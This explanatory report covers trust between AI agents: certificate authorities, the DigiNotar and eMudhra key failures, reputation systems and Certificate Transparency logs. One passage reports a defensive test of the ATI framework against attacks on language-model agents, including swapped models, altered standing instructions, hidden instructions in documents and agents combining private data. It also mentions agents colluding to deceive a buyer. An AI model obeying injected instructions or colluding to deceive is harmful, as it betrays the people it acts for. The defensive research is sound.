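# Trust in AI agents: certificate authorities, platform scores and administrators compared with checks by independent peers

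## What an agent must prove, and who can vouch for it

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and acts through tools, often without a person approving each step. Agents already book travel, compare prices and complete purchases for a principal, the person or organisation they act for, and the other party may also be an agent. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, an open protocol from November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), an open protocol from April 2025, lets agents find and message one another (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, 2025). Neither protocol establishes whether an unfamiliar agent can be trusted. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, describes that question as still open in the World Economic Forum's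 *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), which also includes forecasts of 3 to 5 trillion dollars in agent-run transactions by 2030.

Suppose a small manufacturer gives a purchasing agent 5,000 dollars to buy replacement sensors that match a technical specification. In a public directory, the agent finds a good price from a supplier agent it has never dealt with. The entry gives a name, a list of products and an address for orders, and whoever runs the supplier agent wrote all of it. The purchasing agent is the relying party, meaning that it must decide whether to trust this information.

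Directories of this kind exist, but many of their entries don't lead to a working agent. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and counted more than 170,000 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and at least one working address. The purchasing agent may therefore get no answer, and if it does get one, it still has the harder task of deciding whether to trust the agent that replied.

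### Four questions about the supplier

The purchasing agent needs to establish who is behind the supplier agent, what that agent is allowed to do, whether it is competent, and how it has behaved before. These four questions are easy to confuse because a good answer to one makes the others seem settled.

An agent is not a legal person, so the party to be identified is a human or a company. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "identity binding" for authenticating that party and linking it to an agent or its actions, and compare it to a car's licence plate. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the party's name and release it only when, for example, a court asks.

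An agent may represent a genuine company but have no authority to offer a discount or promise delivery by Friday, and a hijacked program may hold a genuine permission. *Provable Authority* (2026) therefore requires proof of the running program's identity together with proof of its current authority for the particular action. The supplier has the same worry about the buyer. Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance points out that payment systems developed around a human at the checkout and offer little support for authority that a person has delegated to software. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) fills part of that gap with "mandates", signed records of what a user wants to buy and within which limits, which the agent can show to the merchant.

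Competence is the hardest of the four to document. Developers can make claims about their own agents, but Chan and colleagues doubt that a counterparty could assess them, since even careful tests of AI systems can mislead in subtle ways. For some tasks, they suggest, the buyer can check the work instead, for example by running the code a programming agent delivers. The purchasing agent could likewise compare the quoted sensor with the specification before it pays, but this would only show whether that quotation fits, not whether the next one will. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists verifying agents' capabilities among the questions for future research.

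Past conduct seems more tangible, though a good record may be little guide to how an agent will do the job in hand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the threshold that a relying party sets privately for a given task. An agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) also distinguishes the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind the score. A five-star score looks the same in a directory whether it comes from six buyers or six thousand.

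Existing tools cover the four questions unevenly, as one working system shows. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a trust service that Kroehl's own company runs. The service gives each agent an identifier, a credential that states its permissions, signed records of its dealings and a score computed from those records. It therefore has separate tools for identity, permission and conduct, but none for competence, which a relying party has to infer from the records.

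### Signatures, hashes and credentials

All these instruments rely on a few cryptographic methods. To sign messages, a party generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it hands out. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes even one digit of the message, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or who the holder was.

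A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file to match it. A supplier that publishes the hash of its price list on Monday therefore cannot swap the list unnoticed on Tuesday, although the hash does not show that the list was accurate to begin with. Under ERC-8004, large documents are stored on ordinary servers or file networks, and the ledger records their addresses and hashes.

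A credential is a signed document in which an issuer names the holder's key, asserts something about the holder and gives an expiry date. A certificate is a credential that ties a key to a name. Kroehl gives an example in which a bank authorises a shopping agent to place orders at one shop but not to access the shop's administration pages. The credential caps the value of each transaction, allows at most twenty requests an hour between eight in the morning and eight in the evening, Zurich time, and expires after three months.

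Suppose the supplier agent presents a credential saying that its key belongs to a registered company. The purchasing agent first checks the issuer's signature. Then it sends the supplier a fresh random number to sign, because a thief who has only copied the credential can't sign without the private key. It also checks that the credential hasn't expired and that the issuer hasn't revoked it. Another issuer may need to vouch for the issuer's own key, which is how web certificates form chains. No calculation can establish whether the issuer tried to check that the statement was true.

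### One party's word, or many checks

There are broadly two ways to deal with that remaining doubt. Authority-based trust relies on the word of one designated party, such as an organisation that signs certificates, a platform that publishes a score, or an administrator who admits agents to a network. Verification-based trust relies on checks by several independent parties, or on evidence that anyone can recheck.

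The history of TRUSTe, a firm that certified the privacy practices of websites, shows the risk of the first course. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe often carried out none of the checks it advertised. They also cite evidence from Edelman in 2009 that websites with the firm's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. They interpret this as adverse selection. A dubious site has much more to gain from a certificate than a site that visitors already trust.

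A system of peer checks can still depend on an authority. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a payment market that any agent may join, in which buyers and sellers extend trust to one another along a network of links. A newcomer gets its first link through a designated "TrustRoot", and a new seller pays a fee for that link that it cannot recover. The protection against cheats assumes that the TrustRoots are honest. Somebody has to choose them, and whoever does so exercises authority, even if peers carry out every later check.

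Authorities can open themselves to inspection. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a prototype directory with a single root service at the top. Registrations and later changes go into a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Outsiders can therefore see what the root did, although they still cannot overrule it.

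Kroehl wants to go further and let anyone recompute from public data whether a marketplace's owner followed its own published admission rules. Kroehl acknowledges that if the test is whether enough independent parties have adopted a rule, whoever counts those parties and judges their independence becomes a new authority. Kroehl therefore proposes turning the count into a fixed calculation that everyone can repeat. This removes the need for a privileged counter, but the people who chose the formula and its thresholds still have influence, and for now a single organisation also runs the registry.

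The two kinds of trust therefore differ in degree. They can be compared by how many parties would have to lie or make a mistake before the purchasing agent is deceived, and by whether an outsider could find out. A single certifier with private files does badly on both measures. Ten reviewers should do better, unless one person controls all ten (a Sybil attack).

### Accountability in four parts

Any of these arrangements can fail. The supplier agent may pass every check, take the 5,000 dollars and ship nothing, and then it matters whether anyone has to answer for it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, mention a review that found 113 conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. The most useful definition here is a narrow one from Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which treats accountability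 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone falls short of this, because information can be public without anyone in particular having to examine it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI and finds that too many of today's systems fail it, because the people affected can neither question nor sanction them.

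Computer scientists tend to describe accountability as a sequence. Jaggard and Feigenbaum's *Accountability and Identifiability* lists prevention, detection, evidence, judgement and punishment. Once a purchase has gone wrong, identification, evidence, judgement and sanction matter most.

- **Identification** leads from the act to a responsible party. Without it, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) puts it, one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". Even a definite name may belong to a front man.
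- **Evidence** must convince someone who was not there. A signed order and a signed receipt can do that; a chat log that either side could have edited is much weaker.
- **Judgement** needs somebody, or some agreed procedure, with the power to decide the dispute.
- **Sanction** covers the consequences, and these do not all help the victim. Cranefield and Oren distinguish punishment from redress, compensation and measures against repetition. A supplier that loses its directory listing has suffered a sanction, and the manufacturer is still out of pocket.

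Software agents are especially hard to identify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent under sanction could copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start a new one to escape its debts. For the simpler case, where a human is responsible for the agent, it suggests that the agent might have to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage it causes. It treats agents without an identifiable owner as a separate problem.

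Researchers disagree on whether an agent must be identifiable to be accountable. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* holds that only a reliable path to a definite legal principal carries legal force. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) use a less demanding working definition in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*. They consider an entity accountable if, whenever it breaks a rule, there is some chance that it is or could be punished, meaning that it ends up worse off than if it had complied. Their example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the rule is to bid what the item is worth to you, a bidder who breaks it may lose by doing so but cannot gain, even though nobody identifies the bidder or notices the violation.

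A stake is money that a party deposits in advance and forfeits if misconduct is proven. It works on a similar principle, but only up to the amount deposited. If the nameless supplier has deposited 1,000 dollars and disappears with 5,000, it is 4,000 dollars ahead. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the cheat also gives up future business and bears the cost of starting again under a new identity. Where both of these losses are small, the deposit is nearly the only deterrent, and for larger losses the victim will want a person to sue. Each mechanism in the following sections has to be examined on these four parts.

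### Six bases of trust between agents

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the reasons one agent might trust another into six categories. The table applies these categories to the sensor purchase and to the mechanisms covered in later sections.

| Basis | What the purchasing agent goes by | Where it occurs | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential from an issuer | Certificate authorities, administrator approval, signed endorsements | The issuer may be careless, and the credential may outlast the good conduct |
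| Claim | The supplier's description of itself | Directory entries, A2A's agent cards | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Evidence that can be verified again | Public logs, repeatable checks | It covers only what someone has specified, often at a high cost |
| Stake | A deposit that misconduct forfeits | Bonds posted by suppliers or checkers | A large enough gain outweighs it |
| Reputation | Ratings and past dealings | Platform scores, peer ratings | It lags behind conduct and invites fake reviews |
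| Constraint | Limits on what an agent can do | Spending caps, restricted access | It also restricts useful work |

The six do not divide neatly between trust in authorities and trust in independent peers. A brief can come from one ministry or from twenty trading partners, and relying on a reputation score that a single platform computes in private means trusting an authority. A vote among AI checkers is also hard to classify. Hu and Rong group validation by a quorum with cryptographic proofs as a safeguard for high-stakes actions, but a vote collects opinions, so it is closer to a set of briefs.

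Actual protocols combine several bases for trust. Hu and Rong interpret A2A as relying on claims and constraints, and AP2 as combining briefs, proofs and constraints. ERC-8004 is designed to support claims, briefs, reputation, proof and stake. It handles proof and stake through a registry where independent validators record checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this validation registry on the main networks by May 2026, so the directory available to agents lacked the strongest part of the scheme.

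Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and that identity is necessary for tracing an agent but does not make it trustworthy. They would require more as the stakes rise. For small, reversible payments, they ask for signed orders, durable receipts and a modest bond. For actions with material consequences, they would require proofs or validation by several parties, as well as a deposit or insurance matched to the worst possible loss. Their comparison rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and the proofs they prefer are hard to apply to ordinary goods. The supplier agent can prove that it forwarded the order to a warehouse, but it has no comparable way to prove that the sensors will still read correctly in a year. The manufacturer may do better to address that risk by restricting its own spending, for example with a limit of 200 dollars on any first order, which caps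 the loss before anyone has vouched for the supplier.

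## Certificate authorities: what their signature proves and how it fails

A spending limit protects the manufacturer whoever the supplier is. For a larger order, the purchasing agent needs a third party to vouch for the supplier's identity. Certificate authorities (CAs) have provided this service on the web since the 1990s. They are organisations that sign certificates, and browsers and other software accept their signatures. The padlock in a browser depends on such a certificate, and so do most exchanges between agents, because MCP and A2A messages sent over the internet normally use the same encrypted connections, known as TLS (Transport Layer Security).

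### From key pair to padlock

Suppose the supplier wants a certificate for its order address, orders.example.com. Its server generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and sends the CA a request containing the domain name and the public key. It signs the request with the private key, which shows the CA that the applicant holds that key.

The CA then checks that the applicant controls the domain. It usually gives the applicant a random string to publish at a fixed address on the website or in the domain's records in DNS, the internet's address book. The CA looks for the string from several points on the network, so that an attacker who has diverted traffic in one place can't easily fool it. Software handles the exchange in seconds, and the non-profit CA Let's Encrypt charges nothing for it. For more expensive certificates, the CA also compares the application with company records.

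If the check succeeds, the CA signs a certificate that ties the key to the domain. The CA keeps its most valuable key, the root key, offline and uses it to sign certificates for a few intermediate authorities. These intermediates do the everyday work of signing website certificates with their own keys. The signatures form a chain from the root through an intermediate to orders.example.com.

The client, which may be a browser or the purchasing agent's own software, has a root store, the list of CAs it trusts by default. It checks each signature in the chain until it reaches a root on that list, compares the name in the certificate with the address it meant to reach, and checks that the certificate is within its validity dates. The server must also sign part of the opening exchange with its private key.

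Certificates expire to limit the harm from an undetected key theft. Since March 2026 the industry's rules have capped the life of a website certificate at 200 days, and the cap is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. If a key leaks before the certificate expires, the CA can revoke the certificate by adding its serial number to a signed list. This helps only clients that check the list. The makers of Chrome and Firefox automatically send condensed revocation lists to their browsers, but most other programs never check whether a certificate has been revoked.

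### What a valid certificate leaves open

After these steps, the purchasing agent has verified that it has an encrypted connection to whoever controls orders.example.com. If the certificate is the more expensive kind, it also identifies a registered company. None of this shows whether the supplier has any sensors in stock, whether the agent at that address may offer a discount, or whether the last ten customers got their goods. A fraudster who registers a lookalike domain for a few dollars can get a certificate as valid as the real supplier's without any error by the CA.

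An authority can also try to certify conduct, as TRUSTe did with its seal. Edelman's 2009 data showed strong adverse selection, with sites that had the seal more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, even among complex commercial sites alone. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared to indicate slightly better sites.

If any online shop can buy a seal for a fee, crooked shops may be more likely to buy it than honest ones because they have more to gain from it. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 shops, 50 of them crooked, 40 crooked shops and 200 honest ones might buy the seal. One in six shops with the seal would then be crooked, compared with about one in 76 without it. Only a check that crooked shops fail can reverse this, and such checks cost the certifier money and reduce its number of customers.

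Web certificates largely avoid the problem because they have become universal. Browsers warn visitors away from sites without one, so both honest and dishonest sites get one, and having one is almost no evidence of whether a site is honest. A voluntary "verified agent" badge in an agent directory would be much more like the TRUSTe seal.

### Any issuer, any name

Even the narrow claim about the domain depends on every CA in the root store. The supplier may have chosen its own CA carefully, but in most cases any CA in the store can sign for any name, and the purchasing agent's software will accept the certificate. A domain owner can publish a DNS record naming the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. CAs have to respect that record, but clients don't check it, so it doesn't protect against a CA that an intruder controls.

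If each of n issuers fails independently with probability p in a given year, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. MK, in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*, puts the number of organisations that every major browser trusts at roughly a hundred. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that lets an outsider forge certificates. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Over ten years it rises to 63%.

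In practice, some issuers are less careful than others, and the worst one matters most. If 99 of them had a failure rate of 0.01% and the last had one of 5%, the total would still be 5.9%, most of it due to a single company that most website owners have never heard of. Improving the other 99 would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

Requiring signatures from two different CAs would greatly reduce the risk. On the original assumptions, the chance that two or more of the hundred fail in the same year is about 0.5%. That figure assumes independent failures, and two CAs that run the same faulty software could easily fail together. The web has never adopted such a rule, so a false certificate needs only one bad signature to be accepted.

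In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and on 10 July used them to issue a certificate covering all of Google's addresses. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the forged certificates it found, but didn't tell the browser makers. At the end of August, a Gmail user in Iran posted a question about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to sign for Google's sites. The security firm Fox-IT later counted 531 forged certificates and found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the one for Google, which could have let an interceptor read the users' mail. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for public services, took over its operations, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

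### eMudhra: eight keys between 4 and 237

A CA's private keys can be compromised without a break-in like the one at DigiNotar. On 17 October 2026, a researcher known only as Wayne sent the browser makers the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with eight valid signatures. Wayne had made each signature with the private key of a different intermediate authority belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA (*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, 2026). Six of the eight authorities could sign certificates for websites, and two could sign them for software publishers. In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) calls this the first full compromise of private keys able to issue trusted web certificates.

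Wayne hadn't stolen anything. In eMudhra's type of cryptography, the private key is a whole number d, and the public key is the sum of d copies of a fixed, publicly known point G on an elliptic curve. Computing d × G is easy, but if d is a random number of about 116 digits, there are too many candidates to work back from the result to d. eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone could compute G, 2G, 3G and so on until the result matched the public key printed in the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in under a second. The certificates looked normal because even 4 × G is a valid point on the curve.

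The error dates from 30 April 2025, when eMudhra created keys for 24 subordinate authorities in a key generation ceremony, the formal procedure a CA uses for its most sensitive keys. According to Cisco Talos' *Compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026), a flaw in a step that packed and unpacked the keys produced a second, weak set alongside the proper one. By eMudhra's own account, summarised in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026), staff had modified the usual script to test moving keys between data centres, and the weak keys had almost the same names as the strong ones. Eight of the weak keys ended up in the certificates. In May 2025 another CA, Sectigo, cross-signed all eight, so clients that trusted Sectigo's root accepted them too.

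A warning came within weeks, when eMudhra signed revocation lists for six of the intermediates with the strong keys and the signatures failed verification because the certificates contained the weak ones. In its incident report to Mozilla (2025), the maker of Firefox, eMudhra blamed the use of a wrong private key and said it had published six new lists "with right signature". It had re-signed them with the weak keys. Around the same time, according to another report to Mozilla (2025), eMudhra's spam filter caught an outsider's message about a problem, and the company missed the 24-hour deadline for a preliminary answer. Mozilla closed the case on the signatures about two months after opening it. Both eMudhra and Mozilla had seen that the keys didn't match, and both accepted an explanation that got the signatures to verify but left the weak keys in place.

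An outsider also came close to finding the key with the private value 4. In November 2025 someone suggested to Hanno, who develops a tool for finding insecure keys, that the tool should look for elliptic-curve keys with small private values. Hanno already had a script that generated such keys with values up to 16, and regularly scanned a public database of CA certificates. Checking the database for the generated keys would have exposed the key about eleven months earlier, but Hanno looked for a more elegant method and got busy with other work.

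The large browser makers acted quickly after Wayne reported the keys. The hours in the table come from MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*.

| Client | Protection against the weak keys | What users had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 17 October 2026, by 19:45 UTC | Nothing |
| Firefox | 17 October, by 22:59 UTC | Nothing |
| Apple devices | 19 October | Nothing |
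| Microsoft platforms | 20 October | Nothing |
| Python, Node.js, Go, curl and similar software | When a corrected version reached the machine | Install the update, and in some cases rebuild their own programs |

eMudhra revoked the certificates on 18 October and Sectigo revoked its cross-signed copies a day later, but that did nothing for the clients in the last row. As Helme explains, most programs other than browsers trust a list of CAs stored on disk and by default never ask whether a certificate has been revoked. Nor do they require a certificate to appear in a public transparency log, as the main browsers do. Those logs contained no website certificate from the eight intermediates, so a forged one could not have worked in an up-to-date Chrome, Firefox or Safari.

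AI agents typically connect through these libraries, so quick action by a browser maker does little to protect them. Between April 2025 and the day its operator installed an update, the purchasing agent could have accepted a forged certificate for any supplier, bank or model provider. An attacker would also have had to intercept or redirect the agent's traffic, which a government or hostile network operator could do but a casual thief could not. Schneier (2026), in *Compromised TLS Certificates*, relays an early assessment that the most immediate threat was to VPN users in countries with governments that could do this.

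Nobody has shown that anyone exploited the keys. Cisco Talos had seen no malicious use by 21 October, and eMudhra has said that none of the affected authorities issued a certificate to a website or user. But eMudhra's statement covers only the certificates it signed itself. An attacker who had worked out a key could have signed others on a private computer, and neither eMudhra's records nor the public logs would include them.

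Five days later, on 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would withdraw from the global market for TLS certificates. That business brought in about 1% of the company's revenue, and the company gave as its reason the growing burden of compliance and attention for so small a return (IANS, *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident*, 2026). eMudhra's shares fell 20% (Free Press Journal, *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw*, 2026). The company hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate (Hochstein, *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, 2026). Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the official record of the case, was still open on 10 November.

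### Who governs the authorities

A handful of software makers ended eMudhra's role as a web CA. Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google each run a root programme that decides which CAs their products trust. Many smaller lists, including those that curl and Python programs commonly use, are copies of Mozilla's. CAs and browser makers jointly write the common technical rules through the CA/Browser Forum, but a CA that a browser maker drops cannot appeal to a higher body within the system.

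Google used this power in 2025, although no attack was known. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) explained why Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome's policy requires every CA to bring its users more value than risk. Google said that both companies showed a pattern of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, and had made no measurable progress after incidents. It announced the decision on 30 May, and the change took effect with Chrome 139, around 1 August.

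The method spared existing customers because Chrome continued to accept certificates whose earliest receipt from a transparency log was dated 31 July 2025 or before. It refused those with later receipts. The log's date is more reliable than the date in the certificate, which the CA writes and could backdate. Companies could still choose to trust the two CAs on their own machines. The change didn't apply to Chrome on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent Google from using its own list.

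*Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary on the decision, defends it as accountability in practice. It argues that CAs rarely lose their place over a single mishap, and more often lose it for naming a superficial cause, repeating an old mistake, or promising changes that never come. eMudhra's wrong-key explanation of June 2025 is a good example of a superficial cause, which suggests that the browser makers' test is sensible. It also suggests that they can't always apply the test in time, because they depend heavily on what the CAs tell them.

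Browser makers' power can override that of governments. When eMudhra applied to Mozilla in 2018, MK reports, it cited its work for India's tax authorities and army as evidence that browsers should trust it. In 2026, Mozilla nevertheless removed the root above the weak intermediates, and Chrome scheduled its own removal for 27 October, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Customers also had to replace sound certificates under the same root, about 30,000 by eMudhra's estimate. Firefox users reported that two Indian government websites would no longer load, including the portal where small businesses register, and Mozilla filed both complaints under the eMudhra case.

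Certificate authorities (CAs) have advantages that a large group of independent reviewers would find hard to match. A relying party can check a certificate in a fraction of a second without having dealt with the other side before, and the certificate can be free for the website. When something goes wrong, the certificate identifies the responsible CA. The evidence is often public, and in the case of Wayne's eight signatures it was indisputable. A few companies could shut out a bad CA for most web users within hours.

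Of the four parts of accountability, the system is strong on identification and evidence, and its judges are quick, though unelected. The sanctions are less convincing. Removal destroyed DigiNotar, but it is much less of a threat to a company that earns 1% of its revenue from web certificates, and such a company may have less incentive to test a ceremony script before using it. Removal also compensates nobody: eMudhra's statement offered customers free replacement certificates, but someone whose connection an attacker had intercepted would have to discover the interception and then go to court for compensation. The judges also have interests of their own. Google, for example, runs a CA that competes with the ones it polices.

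### Authorities for agents, without a common root

AI agents could have their own certificates, in addition to those of the websites they connect to, and the designers of such a system can avoid some of the web's mistakes. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that every organisation run a CA for its own agents. Two organisations that want to work together exchange their CAs' public keys, with no root CA above them. Each CA may certify only its own organisation's agents.

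Because of this last rule, an impostor under ATI could pose as the sensor supplier only if the supplier's own CA failed. On the web, a failure at any of a hundred CAs could allow it. On the earlier assumptions, the rule cuts the annual risk for that one name from 9.5% to 0.1%. Web certificates can already restrict a CA to certain names, but most CAs in browsers' root stores operate without such limits.

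An ATI request passes through several checks before the receiving organisation acts on it:

- **Identity.** The agent signs the request, and its identifier must be the hash of its public key.
- **Trust.** A recognised CA must have signed the agent's certificate for its own organisation, and the certificate must be neither expired nor revoked.
- **Attestation.** The agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) must match the versions that its organisation approved.
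- **Policy.** Fixed rules apply to every use of a database. One organisation can read another's records but not change them, nobody can process the same transaction twice, and a sensitive office releases only one record at a time.

A signed log then records each permitted action with the agent's identifier and the model it used. Every entry contains the hash of the one before, which makes later changes detectable. But someone could delete the latest entries without being detected, because nothing records how long the log should be.

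The attestation step goes further than a web certificate by checking what the agent is running. This matters because an operator can replace an agent's model without changing its key or certificate. In the version that Nguyen and Husain released as software, the caller's CA writes the approved configuration into the agent's credentials, and the caller's computer sends a signed report of what is running. The receiver compares the two. However, an attacker who controls the caller's computer can send a false report, and the receiver cannot detect it.

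Nguyen and Husain tested a prototype in a simulated network of eight universities, with agents for admissions, financial aid, student records and advising. They tested attacks on two of the universities, using 14 kinds of attack, each in five wordings on five language models and normally run three times. A panel of five AI models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Without any of the checks, the agents resisted 43% of attacks because the models sometimes refused, and with all the checks they resisted 84%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them (92% against 91%), and the checks added about 174 millionths of a second to a request.

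| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognised issuer | 53% | 100% |
| CA vouches for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% |
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% |
| Agent's standing instructions altered | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
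| Hidden instructions in a document | 51% | 52% |
| Authorised agents combine private data | 31% | 32% |

The rows that reach 100% are the most reliable part of the result, because ordinary code makes those decisions without the language model. The swapped model, for example, did its work competently in every trial, so nothing in its behaviour could have revealed the swap. The overall averages deserve less weight because they depend on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose to include, and for three of the 14 they inferred some values from how the checks work. The agents also ran on small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the refusal rates without ATI are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Everything ran inside a single program, with no real network or independently managed CAs.

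In the last row's attack, every agent is who it claims to be. A request collects a student's financial-aid data from one office and grades from another, and combines them into a single profile. Every certificate is valid, every configuration is approved, and each office is entitled to provide its part. The checks cannot distinguish this from a legitimate task that needs both offices, so a rule against the attack would also block legitimate work. ATI lets the request through and marks it in the log for a human to review. The change from 31% to 32% is well within the 10 to 25 points by which results varied at random. The same limit applies when a supplier and a reviewer agree to deceive a buyer, since certificates can establish who they are but cannot reveal their agreement.

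ATI is also poorly suited to the purchasing agent's first deal with a stranger. Every pair of organisations must exchange keys to recognise each other, so eight organisations need 28 exchanges and a thousand would need 499,500. Nguyen and Husain's design doesn't cover how to vet new members, and they list ways of discovering them as future work. Even after keys are exchanged, the sensor supplier owns its CA, so if it plans to take the 5,000 dollars and ship nothing, the CA will still issue a valid certificate to the agent that takes the order.

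## Public logs and repeated checks: how outsiders watch certificate authorities

DigiNotar's forged certificate for Google's addresses worked for about seven weeks in 2011, and for most of that time hardly anyone except its victims could have seen it. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the break-in at DigiNotar led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates CAs sign. The sensor supplier can search these logs for any certificate for orders.example.com that it never requested.

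### How a log proves what it contains

Logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree so that outsiders don't have to trust the operator not to delete an embarrassing entry, as they would with an ordinary list. The tree is built from hashes, the short file fingerprints introduced earlier. The tree below contains four certificates, A to D. H(x, y) stands for the hash of x and y joined together.

```
                  root = H(e, f)
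                 /              \
         e = H(a, b)          f = H(c, d)
         /        \            /        \
     a = H(A)  b = H(B)    c = H(C)  d = H(D)
        |         |           |         |
      cert A    cert B      cert C    cert D
```

Each parent is the hash of its two children, so the root depends on every certificate. If someone changes one letter of certificate B, b, e and the root all change. The log operator signs the root and publishes it. *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, computes parents the same way for a related kind of log.

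Suppose the supplier wants to check that certificate C is in the log. The log sends an inclusion proof, which here consists of two hashes, d and e. The supplier computes c from the certificate, combines c with d to get f, combines e with f, and compares the result with the signed root. An inclusion proof has about one hash per level of the tree, so for a log of a billion certificates it has only about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.

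A consistency proof shows that the operator has removed nothing from the log. Suppose the log grows by two certificates, E and F. New entries go on the right, so the new tree consists of the old one plus a small branch with the hash g, and the new root is H(old root, g). The log sends g, and anyone who kept the old root can compute H(old root, g) and compare it with the new root. If the operator had dropped certificate B, the left half of the tree would no longer produce the old root, and the operator could not find a value of g that made the two match. If the new tree doesn't split into the old tree and a single new branch, the log has to send a few more hashes.

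An operator could still keep two trees and show one of them only to a victim. To catch this, people have to compare the roots they have received. *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, an early draft of the logging standard, notes that comparing roots and consistency proofs exposes such a log efficiently. The operator has signed both roots, so the evidence is hard to deny.

Updating the tree can take time, and website owners usually want their certificates at once. So when a CA submits a certificate, the log replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, traditionally 24 hours. The CA normally puts the SCTs into the finished certificate. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that anyone who has seen an SCT can later demand an inclusion proof, and that a log's failure to provide one is evidence of misconduct. That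 evidence may come too late for the victim of a false certificate. The Hacker News' *Certificate Authority* page reports that Google is now developing Merkle Tree Certificates for Chrome, mainly to prepare for quantum computers. With these certificates, the server presents an inclusion proof instead of an SCT.

### Logs, browsers and monitors

A log accepts any certificate that leads back to a root it recognises, so a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is no evidence that the CA did its checks properly. Logging can expose a bad certificate but cannot stop a CA from issuing it, and the certificate works until somebody reacts.

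Browsers make logging compulsory. Under the policy in Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome rejects a publicly trusted certificate that lacks the required SCTs. Chrome checks how many SCTs there are, who runs the logs, and whether those logs are in good standing. Many browsers require SCTs from at least two logs. A thief with a stolen CA key therefore has to publish a forged certificate before Chrome will accept it. Google also monitors the log operators. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that tests whether logs are reachable, include the certificates their operators promised to include, and produce consistent trees. Chrome's security engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

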